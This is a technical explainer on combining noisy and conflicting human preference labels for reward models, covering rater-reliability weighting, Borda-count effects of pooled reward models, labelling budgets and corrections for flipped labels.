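A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20. One who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so two of them have a combined weight of 0.81 and the accurate rater outvotes them. When they both disagree with the accurate rater, the odds that the accurate rater is right are 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. Six of the weaker raters could outvote the accurate one, but five could not. A rater who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is right 30% of the time has a weight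 of −0.85, so their vote for an answer counts against it.

The full method estimates a separate error rate for each right answer. If a rater accepts 40% of incorrect replies but rejects only 5% of correct ones, the method can therefore treat that rater's rejections as stronger evidence than their acceptances. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) used simulated raters to test whether this detail helps. Dawid-Skene recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels than majority voting did, or 3.0 to 3.5 points more when none of the raters was adversarial. A simpler rule, which raised a rater's weight after each agreement with the consensus, barely improved on majority voting. Even mediocre raters agreed with the consensus more often than not, so they typically reached the same maximum weight as the experts.

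These simulated votes were independent, as the algorithm assumes. Real raters who make the same mistakes would agree with one another, and the algorithm would treat their agreement as accuracy. If four of five raters always choose the longer reply and the fifth checks the facts, the algorithm will rate the fifth as unreliable. Dawid and Skene called their procedure a "slow but sure" way to find the estimates that best fit the data, but those estimates can still be wrong.

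With only two raters, their answers alone can't show which one is more accurate. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models to classify code comments, so it started the algorithm from 400 labels that people had checked. A few hundred expert labels would also help to detect an error that many raters share, unless the experts make it too.

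### Reliability estimates for preference data

Dawid-Skene needs several people to answer the same question, but many preference datasets have only one rater per comparison. Newer methods can estimate reliability by comparing each rater's choices with a reward model fitted to everyone's data. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust value αₖ for each rater k to the Bradley-Terry formula:

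P(rater k chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−αₖ(r(A) − r(B)))

If A's reward is 2 higher than B's, a rater with a trust value of 1 picks A 88% of the time. A rater with a trust value of 0 picks at random, and one with a trust value of −1 picks A 12% of the time. If someone misreads the scale and answers everything in reverse, the model can therefore flip their choices and learn from them.

However, changing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predictions the same, so the data alone can't show whether most raters are reliable and a few answer in reverse, or the other way round. The method starts with all rewards at zero and all raters counting equally, so the larger group determines the direction. If most raters are fooled in the same way, the method will flip the answers of those who aren't. In synthetic tests where most raters were reliable, it found the right direction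 about 99% of the time. It also outperformed three other methods on four simulated control tasks.

Small samples also make estimates of a rater's reliability inaccurate. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated reliability for the raters in MultiPref, a dataset in which crowd workers and experts compared chatbot replies. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, scores averaged 0.646 and most were between 0.5 and 0.8. Scores below 0.4 came mainly from people who had labelled very few items. Someone who is right 65% of the time has a 24% chance of getting at most two out of five right, so a developer who excluded people on so little evidence would lose many useful raters. Shrinking each estimate towards the group's average would reduce the problem.

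Ordinary users are harder to check than paid raters, because each writes their own prompts and has no obligation to answer carefully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing users two replies, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker one. If people who pay attention prefer the stronger model's reply with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

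1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

If μ is 70%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model's reply 70% of the time, while someone who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time. A user who picks it 60% of the time therefore has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5. Cai and Li estimate these values with expectation-maximisation and train only on answers from the more attentive users. They need many answers per user, because someone who clicks at random on 20 comparisons has a 6% chance of picking the stronger model at least 14 times (70%).

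Their analysis also assumes that μ is known and the same for everyone. Without that assumption, a fully attentive user with a μ of 60% would look the same as one with a μ of 100% and an attentiveness of 0.2. A user who carefully chooses the weaker model's replies half the time, perhaps because they are shorter, would look like someone clicking at random. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when the assumption fails.

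### Minorities that look like bad raters

All these methods compare each rater with some consensus, so a person with unusual but consistent preferences can appear unreliable. For example, seven of ten raters might always pick the shorter of two replies, while three always pick the longer one. A method that assumes one right answer will treat the three as almost always wrong. If it estimates that the seven are right 90% of the time and the three 10%, it gives each of the seven a weight of 2.2 and each of the three a weight of −2.2. The minority's votes for long replies then count as votes for short ones. The short replies would also win under majority voting, but the minority's votes would still count for the long ones.

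This problem can also affect questions on which everyone agrees. Suppose half the comparisons are about length and half about factual accuracy, and the three raters judge the facts perfectly. Overall they match the consensus half the time, which gives them a weight of zero, so the algorithm also discards their correct factual judgements. Estimating reliability separately for each kind of question would avoid this.

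Repeating questions would help separate the three from people who click at random, but not from people who answer in reverse. To detect reversed answers, a developer could include some questions with known answers or ask people for their reasons. The choice of whom to exclude can affect many labels. In the analysis by Ghafouri and colleagues, filtering out inconsistent raters reportedly flipped 18.6% of majority harm labels.

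### Questions with several acceptable answers

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that choosing a single winning answer discards other acceptable ones. For example, a question about Malaysia's independence can reasonably be answered with 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge replies to 107 prompts on local topics. Each prompt had three replies and three judges, who could accept any number of the replies. For 79% of prompts, at least two replies were each accepted by two or more people.

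That percentage is less informative than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and random acceptance at that rate would still have left about 80% of prompts with two or more replies that had majority support. The study shows that people often accept several replies when the form allows it. The evidence that they had different cultural or historical interpretations in mind comes from their written explanations. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. A reward model would give a second-placed reply a lower score rather than discard it.

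### What a pooled reward model computes

Separate models for different groups avoid some of these conflicts, but a developer who wants one assistant for everyone has to combine people's preferences. Training a single reward model on everyone's choices combines them by a rule the developer may not have intended. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the model ranks replies by their *Borda count*, a measure from voting theory. This is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the reply to another one.

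The proof assumes that the data contain the same number of comparisons for every pair of replies and that the reward model can give each reply any reward. When the Bradley-Terry formula fits such data as well as possible, each reply's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. Raising a reply's reward raises its predicted chance of beating every other reply, so replies with higher average win rates have higher rewards.

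This rule takes little account of how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions in the United States. Information about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families, is very valuable to a few users and a slight nuisance to the rest. Suppose including it makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point each and the other 20% better off by 10 points each. Users then gain an average of 1.2 points (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). But if everyone chooses the reply that suits them, 80% of choices favour leaving the information out, and the reward model learns to score that reply 1.39 higher.

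Noise in people's choices only partly corrects this. If each user follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the mild majority will pick the reply without the information 73% of the time, while the minority will almost never pick it. That reply still wins 58% of all comparisons. Once a preference is strong enough that someone chooses the same way every time, making it stronger doesn't change the data.

A developer can't tell from choices alone whether the pooled model ranks the replies differently from a ranking by average benefit. If the information were worth only 2 points to the low-income students, it would make users worse off by 0.4 points on average, but the choices wouldn't change as long as everyone picked the reply that suited them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous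 Preferences* proves a similar limit for noisy choices when the developer doesn't know who made them.

The two rankings agree under some conditions, for example when people's tastes vary independently and by the same amount for every reply. Ranking by average benefit gives the most influence to whoever feels most strongly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

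With three or more replies, the Borda count can also overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while 40% prefer B to C and C to A. The table shows how often each reply wins:

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters like A best, and A beats each of the other options head to head, but the pooled model ranks B first because B wins easily against C. Without C in the data, A would rank first.

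The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developer includes, however many raters take part. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model without a separate reward model, has the same weakness. In one example, raising a third reply's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two replies the method prefers. The researchers also reanalysed a survey of 5,101 Americans about buying an electric car. They treated the possible answers as competing options and estimated how much each political group favoured them. The Borda count put "not too likely" first, although no group ranked it first. A modest change in the mix of alternatives produced a different winner.

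Borda counts also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the table, the 60% who like A best could falsely claim to prefer C to B. B would then win only 40% of its comparisons with C, its average would fall to 40%, and A would come first. One paid rater among thousands has little to gain from this, but an organised group of users might gain more.

### Majority labels and split votes

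When several people compare the same two replies, a developer can keep only the winner or record the split. If 60% of people prefer A, training a reward model on the split gives the two replies a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Majority labels exaggerate this gap. A panel of five favours A 68% of the time, so training on the majority labels of many such panels gives a gap of 0.77. With panels of 101, A wins about 98% of the time and the gap is about 3.9. Majority labels therefore describe a divided population less accurately as panels grow.

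On a factual question, this exaggeration is useful. If 60% of people recognise the correct reply, the developer wants the model to favour it by much more than the narrow margin of the vote. So it makes sense to keep the split for questions of taste and estimate one answer for questions of fact, if the developer can tell the two kinds of question apart.

But the split doesn't show whether people share a weak preference or hold strong and opposite ones. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, try to represent disagreement by giving each reply an average reward and a spread. Comparisons alone can't determine these values, since doubling every average and every spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

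The researchers therefore add two *anchor labels* to some replies, one for whether the reply is above a low threshold and one for whether it is above a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and rewards follow a normal distribution. If 84% of judgements put a reply above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its average reward is 1 and its spread is 1. If the first figure is only 60% and the second is still 50%, the average is still 1 but the spread is about 4, which means there is much more disagreement.

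Fang and colleagues report that their method did better than others on four datasets with divided votes, but their anchor labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. Those systems may not disagree in the way people do, so the estimated spread may be a poor measure of human disagreement. It would be better to get the labels by asking several people whether each reply is bad, acceptable or good.

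Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier used a similar model to detect conflicting criteria. They trained it on a dataset from Anthropic in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without labelling which was which. The replies explained 53% of the variation in reward, compared with 89% and 77% for models trained on each half separately. The lower figure correctly indicated that something missing from the data had influenced the choices.

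The researchers then scored replies by a pessimistic estimate, the bottom 1% of the predicted range, so that replies whose value was disputed scored poorly. They tested this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply to a safe one for 25.1% of prompts, while the better of the two versions of their model did so for 13.4%. Without the pessimistic scoring, both versions did worse than the ordinary model on these prompts. The better version's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2% with or without the pessimistic scoring, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2%. Pessimistic scoring suits disagreements about safety, but on matters of taste it would favour bland replies that nobody strongly likes or dislikes.

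### Two pools of raters and one ranking

Combining many judgements can hide large disagreements about individual items. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the crowd workers and experts in MultiPref. Two people from each pool had judged each of 10,461 comparisons between replies from six models. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too, the pools gave different labels 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet ranking the six models by either pool's judgements gave the same order.

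The rankings matched because a model's win rate averages thousands of judgements, and many of the reversals cancelled out. Jha warns that the choice of pool can still matter. Changing the pool typically moved a model's win rate by 1.9 percentage points, so two models that were only 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha calculates that, if the models covered the same range of win rates, changing the pool would alter at least one model's position in 28% of six-model rankings, 86% of ten-model rankings and nearly all twenty-model rankings.

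The item-level disagreement doesn't necessarily show that experts and crowd workers want different things. Leaving ties aside, if everyone in both pools had the same preferences but independently picked the worse reply 18% of the time, two unanimous pairs would still choose opposite replies in about 9% of cases. Comparing two separate pairs of experts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the difference between the pools.

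How the researcher treats split votes can matter more than who the raters are. The two experts disagreed on about half of all comparisons, so those items had no majority. The share of all comparisons with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for breaking these ties. One rule, which Jha tried only as a hypothetical, also changed the positions of four of the six models.

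Jha suggests that reward models are more vulnerable than rankings because they learn from individual labels, but did not test this. Reward models also combine evidence from similar comparisons, so random reversals should partly cancel out, as they do in rankings. A consistent difference between the pools, such as crowd workers preferring longer replies, would not cancel out. Jha also tested three language models as judges, and all three agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Developers who report how often such a judge agrees with people should therefore specify which group of people they used.

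### Working conditions as a possible shared error

Comparing two pools of raters can't reveal an error that both make. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that working conditions might cause such an error. Data workers often have heavy workloads and little support, and some read about abuse, violence or suicide for hours. They propose that sustained strain makes people favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Many raters work under similar conditions, so their preferences might shift in the same direction.

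They calculate that if strain affects 20% of judgements and makes a rater 15 percentage points more likely to pick the more soothing reply in those cases, the overall preference for it rises by 3 points. If raters would otherwise have been evenly divided, the reward model then scores the soothing reply 0.12 higher. The final stage of training can amplify this gap, multiplying the odds that the trained model gives the soothing reply by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a λ of 0.1, the odds more than triple.

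The shift in the raters' judgements is a systematic error, so averaging would not remove it even if the raters were independent. Correlation between raters is a separate problem that makes any estimate less precise. Measuring agreement between raters would not reveal the shift, nor would testing the reward model on new judgements from the same workforce.

The paper contains no data from raters, and its figures for the size of the shift are illustrative. Its evidence about strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and the researchers acknowledge that little is known about people who rank chatbot replies. They describe a pilot study that would measure emotional language in one publicly available model at three stages of its training. The pilot would test whether their measures work, but not whether strain had affected anyone's judgements.

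A developer with its own records could test the idea more directly by checking whether raters' preference for soothing replies grows as they read more distressing material. Such a trend could have other causes, including a change in the mix of prompts, so the researchers also suggest controlled studies that compare raters under neutral and stressful conditions, with ethical review because the studies could retraumatise people.

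## Spending a labelling budget and training on noisy labels

A developer who can pay for forty answers about a reply could ask forty people once each or ten people four times each. Given rough estimates of how much people differ and how much each person's answers to the same question vary, the additive model predicts which design will have the smaller error.

### Comparing designs

Suppose personal differences within a group have a standard deviation of 10 on a 100-point scale, errors of the occasion have one of 20, and everyone shares an error of 5 points. If n people each answer k times, the mean squared error of the group's average is

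5² + 10²/n + 20²/(nk)

| Design | Shared error | Personal differences | Errors of the occasion | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people, asked once | 25 | 10 | 40 | 75 |
| 10 people, asked four times | 25 | 10 | 10 | 45 |
| 40 people, asked once | 25 | 2.5 | 10 | 37.5 |

The last two designs both use forty answers, but forty people average out more personal differences than ten do. No design reduces the error below 25. Asking 4,000 people instead of forty would cost a hundred times as much and reduce the error only from 37.5 to 25.1.

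Forty people are the better choice only if recruiting them is cheap. If each new person costs as much as R answers, because of training and screening for example, the error for a given budget is lowest when

k = √(R × σ²/τ²)

Here σ²/τ² is 400/100, or 4. If R is also 4, each person should answer four times. A budget worth 80 answers would then pay for ten people who answer four times, with an error of 45, or sixteen people who answer once, with an error of 56. But raters usually judge many different pairs, which spreads the cost of recruiting them and makes repeats less attractive.

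If the target is one person's view, repeats are much more valuable. Averaging forty answers from that person, spaced far enough apart to be independent, gives an error of 25 + 400/40, or 35. Averaging one answer each from forty other members of the group gives an error of 137.5, because that average doesn't reflect how the person differs from the group. Even four answers from the person give a lower error, 125. A shrinkage estimate that combines those four answers with the forty from other members reduces the error to about 78.

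If the developer has to find the groups first, each person needs to answer several different questions. Suppose the forty people come equally from two groups whose averages are 16 points apart. Using the overall average for both groups raises the error by 8², or 64, to 101.5. Sorting everyone correctly would reduce the error to 50, but sorting people by a single score would put about 36% of them in the wrong group. Ten repeats of the same question would reduce that to 25%. Ten different questions that each separate the groups as well as the original would reduce it to 13%, provided that people's quirks on one question don't carry over to the next.

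### Reserving some answers for repeats

Developers rarely know these standard deviations in advance, and they often want the data to serve more than one purpose. A sensible default is to spend most of the budget on new pairs and a small share on repeats. For example, 100 raters could make 10,000 comparisons if each one judged

- 80 pairs that nobody else sees
- 15 pairs from a common set of 300, so that five raters judge each pair
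- 5 of their own earlier pairs again, picked at random, at least two weeks later

This dataset covers 8,300 different pairs instead of 10,000, but it lets the developer estimate how often raters contradict themselves. If they reverse their answers on 18% of the 500 repeats, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 21%, which implies an error rate between 8% and 12%. The interval should be slightly wider in practice, because each rater contributes several repeats.

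The common set shows how often raters disagree with one another, and comparing that with the reversal rate gives an estimate of how much their settled views differ. The common set also helps to estimate raters' reliability and find groups among them.

Five repeats are too few to judge an individual rater. A rater with a 10% error rate has a 37% chance of reversing none of the five, and one with a 20% error rate still has a 15% chance. Repeats also don't reveal errors that raters share, so the common set should include some factual pairs that experts have checked.

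All the answers to a pair should go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, a model could score well on the test set by memorising pairs.

### Several labels per pair or more pairs

Researchers disagree about whether to buy a second label for an old item or a first label for a new one. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) summarises the earlier work. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis showed in 2008 that the answer depends on how much a new item costs relative to a label. Ipeirotis and others found in 2014 that repeated labels help only if workers' accuracy is below a threshold.

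Khetan and colleagues argue that this work underrates single labels, because it doesn't use the trained model to check the workers. Their method trains a classifier on the labels, treats its predictions as provisionally correct and estimates each worker's error rates by comparing their labels with those predictions. It then retrains the classifier, weighting each possible answer by its estimated probability. Given enough labels per worker, this works even with one label per item, whereas the Dawid-Skene algorithm would rate every worker as perfect.

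Labelling many items once provably beats labelling fewer items several times if workers are accurate enough. In experiments on image datasets, one of which had labels from real workers, single labels worked better when new images cost almost nothing.

A rough calculation shows why collecting one label per pair works well. If a share e of labels flips at random, any real preference in the data is multiplied by 1 − 2e. An effect half as large takes four times as many observations to detect, so N noisy labels are worth about N(1 − 2e)² clean ones when the choices are close. With e at 30%, 5,000 pairs with one label each are worth about 800 clean labels. If five people instead label each of 1,000 pairs and the developer keeps the majority label, the error rate falls to 16%, but the 1,000 majority labels are worth only about 450 clean ones. Training on all five votes would recover much of the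 difference, though the training set would still contain only a fifth as many pairs.

One reason to label each pair of replies in preference data only once is that language models can produce new pairs cheaply. Most of the cost is paying people to read the replies, and a second label means paying for that reading again.

However, extra pairs help little if their labels are poor. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the initial data barely improved its reward model. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 290,000 pairs from the curated data, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion. The paper puts the cost of a human label at $0.10 to $0.70, and fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months. Software curated most of the remaining data. The results suggest that checking labels can help more than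 collecting them in bulk, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of second labels.

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) compared ways of choosing which pairs to label. With a nearly unlimited budget, a method based on voting theory produced better rankings and more stable rewards than choosing pairs at random. A different method, Swiss InfoGain, got more information from each comparison when the budget was small.

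*PrefMoE* (2026) spread a fixed number of comparisons over more annotators with different preferences, and models that assumed a single standard did worse on simulated control tasks. Filtering out corrupted labels helped little, because the labels correctly reported conflicting preferences. A model with several specialised parts performed about as well as before. These results are consistent with the budget example, where all forty people belong to one group. They don't show that a developer should use fewer annotators, since a small pool may give consistent labels that represent few people.

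Developers could also save money by skipping pairs on which people are nearly evenly split. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, offer some support for this. They study *regret*, the reward lost by choosing the reply that a reward model ranks first instead of the one that is best. They prove that

regret ≤ constant × (squared error of the reward model)^(1/(3 − 2α))

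where α is between 0 and 1 and is higher when people's preferences are clearer. If the squared error is 0.01, the part after the constant is 0.22 when α is 0 and 0.10 when α is 0.5. In simulations, regret rose as the researchers replaced more of the choice probabilities with values between 40% and 60%.

But those simulations made people's choices noisier without making the replies closer in quality. When people split evenly on a real pair because the replies are about equally good, picking the worse one does little harm. The result therefore supports clarifying confusing instructions more than discarding close pairs.

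Collecting several labels per pair is easier to justify for test data, where noise hides differences between models. If 20% of test labels are wrong at random, a ten-point difference in accuracy shows up as six points.

### What noise does to a trained model

Random errors shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores before they change its rankings. Suppose raters prefer reply A to reply B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2. If 20% of the labels flip at random, A wins 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.2, or 73%, of the comparisons, and the model learns a gap of about 1, still in A's favour.

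In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested where this halving occurs in real reward models. (The paper also reports the experiment in which people didn't notice that a chatbot reply was not the one they had chosen.) Wu swapped the preferred and rejected replies in up to half of 160,800 training comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset, then measured the *mean reward margin* on 8,552 test pairs with their original labels. This margin is the average reward of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one.

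According to a curve fitted to the results, the margin of DeBERTa (86 million parameters) halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped, and that of Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion) halved at 32.6%. These two figures are the basis for the paper's claim that one-sixth to one-third of labels must be corrupted before the reward signal halves. The share of test pairs that DeBERTa ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and 4.5 points with 30%.

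Wu concludes that accuracy is a poor warning sign. The arithmetic suggests a milder interpretation, since a smaller margin can leave the ranking unchanged. A developer could also partly compensate for the smaller margin by rescaling the rewards or weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The swapped labels still did some damage. With 30% of labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked about 20% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. The correlation between its rewards and reply length also rose from 0.16 to 0.29. When half the labels were swapped, so that they contained no information about quality, the model still tended to give longer replies higher scores.

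Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with half its labels swapped did no better than picking at random, yet its own scores for the replies it picked kept rising as the number of replies grew. The model trained on the original labels scored the picks, so the test measures departure from that model, not from people's views.

The data also contained errors before the swaps. Wu estimates their rate at 10% to 15%, based on 63% agreement between annotators and researchers. This estimate may be too low, because 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25% if both groups had the same views and erred equally often.

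In the experiments in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), adding 10 percentage points of noise reduced performance by 20 to 30 points only when more than 40% of labels were already wrong. When fewer than 30% were wrong, it reduced performance by less than 10 points. The abstract says that 10 more points of noise can reduce performance by 30 points, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) repeats this claim without saying when it applies.

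Gao and colleagues trained a small language model directly on comparisons and used a larger reward model to judge how often its outputs beat those of the starting model. Training still helped with 45% of labels wrong. At 50%, the labels contained no information and training made the model slightly worse, so a steep fall just before that point is unsurprising.

The most recent evidence comes from *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026). A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled 300,000 comparisons in place of people. In one version of the labels, it always picked the reply it scored higher. In the other, it picked at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The researchers trained smaller reward models on each version and used them to pick from thousands of replies.

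With both clean and noisy labels, the best achievable reward grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation between datasets with clean labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. These percentages measure how well the curve fits, not how much the noise reduced the reward, so we can't conclude from this study that the noise did no harm.

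| Study | Altered labels | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Up to 50%, by three methods | Wins against the starting model | Small losses below 30% noise, steep ones above 40% |
| Wu | Up to 50%, at random | Mean reward margin | Halved at 16.3% or 32.6%, depending on the model |
| Aouad and colleagues | 33.6%, mostly close pairs | Growth of the best reward with more data | Same trend, slightly looser fit |

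These results differ partly because they were measured differently. A margin can halve while the ranking, and therefore the choice of reply, stays mostly the same. It may also matter which pairs are mislabelled. The Bradley-Terry formula changes labels mostly on pairs with similar scores, where a mistake does little harm, while random swaps affect obvious pairs just as often as close ones.

The evidence is inconsistent on whether the type of label noise matters. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between three types of noise at the same rate. Wu found that reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is surprising because a wrong label on an obvious pair should affect the model more. Model size, the amount of data and errors already present in the labels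 could also explain some of the differences.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

If a developer knows that labels flip with probability e, the penalty used in training can take this into account. Let p be the model's predicted probability of the recorded choice. The ordinary penalty is −ln p. *Label smoothing* treats each label as partly a vote for the other reply:

smoothed penalty = (1 − e) × (−ln p) + e × (−ln(1 − p))

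The *unbiased correction* subtracts the second term and divides by 1 − 2e:

unbiased penalty = [(1 − e) × (−ln p) − e × (−ln(1 − p))] / (1 − 2e)

If 20% of labels are flipped and the model gives the better reply an 88% chance, the ordinary penalty for a correct label is 0.13 and the smoothed penalty is 0.53. The unbiased penalty is −0.54 for a correct label and 2.79 for a flipped one. Since 80% of labels are correct, it averages 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79, or 0.13, the same as the ordinary penalty with clean labels.

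The two corrections therefore have opposite effects on the learned rewards. In the earlier example, random flips reduced a reward gap of 2 to about 1. Smoothing reduces the gap further, to 0.56, which limits the damage from any single label. With enough data, the unbiased correction restores the gap to 2.

The unbiased correction magnifies chance variation, however, because it divides by 1 − 2e, where e is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 45%, it multiplies by 10, and Khetan and colleagues warn that such weights become unstable when workers do little better than chance. The penalty also has no lower limit, so if each pair has only one label, a model large enough to memorise the data can keep reducing it by widening every gap, including those based on wrong labels.

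Overestimating the flip rate causes a similar problem. If the true rate is 10%, A wins 80% of recorded choices. A developer who assumes 20% would correct A's share to (0.80 − 0.20)/0.6, which is slightly over 100% when calculated from the unrounded share. No reward gap can match that.

Repeats of very easy pairs are a better guide to e than repeats of all pairs, because most reversals on very easy pairs are slips. Reversals across all pairs also include people wavering between similar replies. The Bradley-Terry formula already allows for that wavering, so using the overall error rate as e would count it twice.

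### Flip rates that vary by pair

A single flip rate is unrealistic if people make more mistakes on long or confusing replies. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate a separate rate ε for each pair. Their penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the recorded reply wins after a possible flip:

probability of the recorded choice = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Christiano and colleagues used this in 2017, with ε fixed at 5%, to allow for random answers. In the new method, a small logistic model predicts ε from the replies' lengths, the probability the language model assigns to their wording, and the gap between their implied rewards. Training first updates only the language model, then alternates between updating the flip rates and the language model.

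The method mainly reduces the influence of surprising labels. If the model gives the recorded choice a 12% chance, ordinary training gives the label a weight of 0.88, and setting ε to 20% lowers that weight to 0.23. If the model gives the recorded choice an 88% chance, the same ε lowers the weight only from 0.12 to 0.09. At an ε of 50%, labels have no influence, and above that the method counts each one as a preference for the other reply.

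To test this, the researchers flipped some of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by an AI system, and trained a language model with a billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of clean test pairs that each version ranked correctly:

| Training method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary direct preference optimisation | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
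| Label smoothing | 67.2 | 59.0 | 53.9 |
| Unbiased correction | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Flip rate varies by pair | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 |

Accuracy fell much faster here than in Wu's experiment, probably because the flips were concentrated in particular kinds of pairs. The researchers flipped labels using a formula whose flip probabilities were closely related to the replies' length. If ordinary training learned the reverse ranking for 40% of pairs, its accuracy would be 0.6 × 68.2 + 0.4 × 31.8, or 54%, close to the result in the table.

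The test therefore suited the new method, which looks for errors related to length. Real mistakes may depend on things the method doesn't measure, such as whether a rater knows the subject. The gain in text quality was also smaller. With 40% of labels flipped, AI judges preferred the new method's replies to the starting model's 69.8% of the time, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

Xu and colleagues prove that the method finds the right rewards if the flip rates are accurate, and the right flip rates if the rewards are accurate. The proofs also leave a gap, because in practice a developer starts without accurate values for either.

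### Shared errors after correction

Suppose B is a longer but worse reply, and 60% of raters choose it because they mistake length for thoroughness. The unbiased correction for a 20% flip rate raises B's share to (0.60 − 0.20)/0.6, or 67%. It strengthens the raters' mistake because it assumes that flips have hidden part of a real preference for B. Smoothing would lower B's share to 56%, but B would still win.

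Letting the flip rate vary doesn't solve this either. A 60% share for B could mean that raters prefer B and label without error, or that they prefer A and their labels are usually flipped. The method has to use what it has learned from other pairs to tell these cases apart. In the UltraFeedback test, most of the other pairs had correct labels. But when raters favour longer responses throughout the dataset, the model learns to favour them too, and the raters' labels no longer stand out as likely errors.

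The flip model's features also limit what it can learn. Xu and colleagues made them independent of the order of the replies, so the model uses the size of the difference in length but not which reply is longer. It can learn that labels are less reliable when lengths differ a lot, but not that raters lean towards the longer reply. A developer could add a feature for which reply is longer, but would then need evidence from another source, such as facts checked by experts, to tell how much of the preference for longer replies is a mistake.
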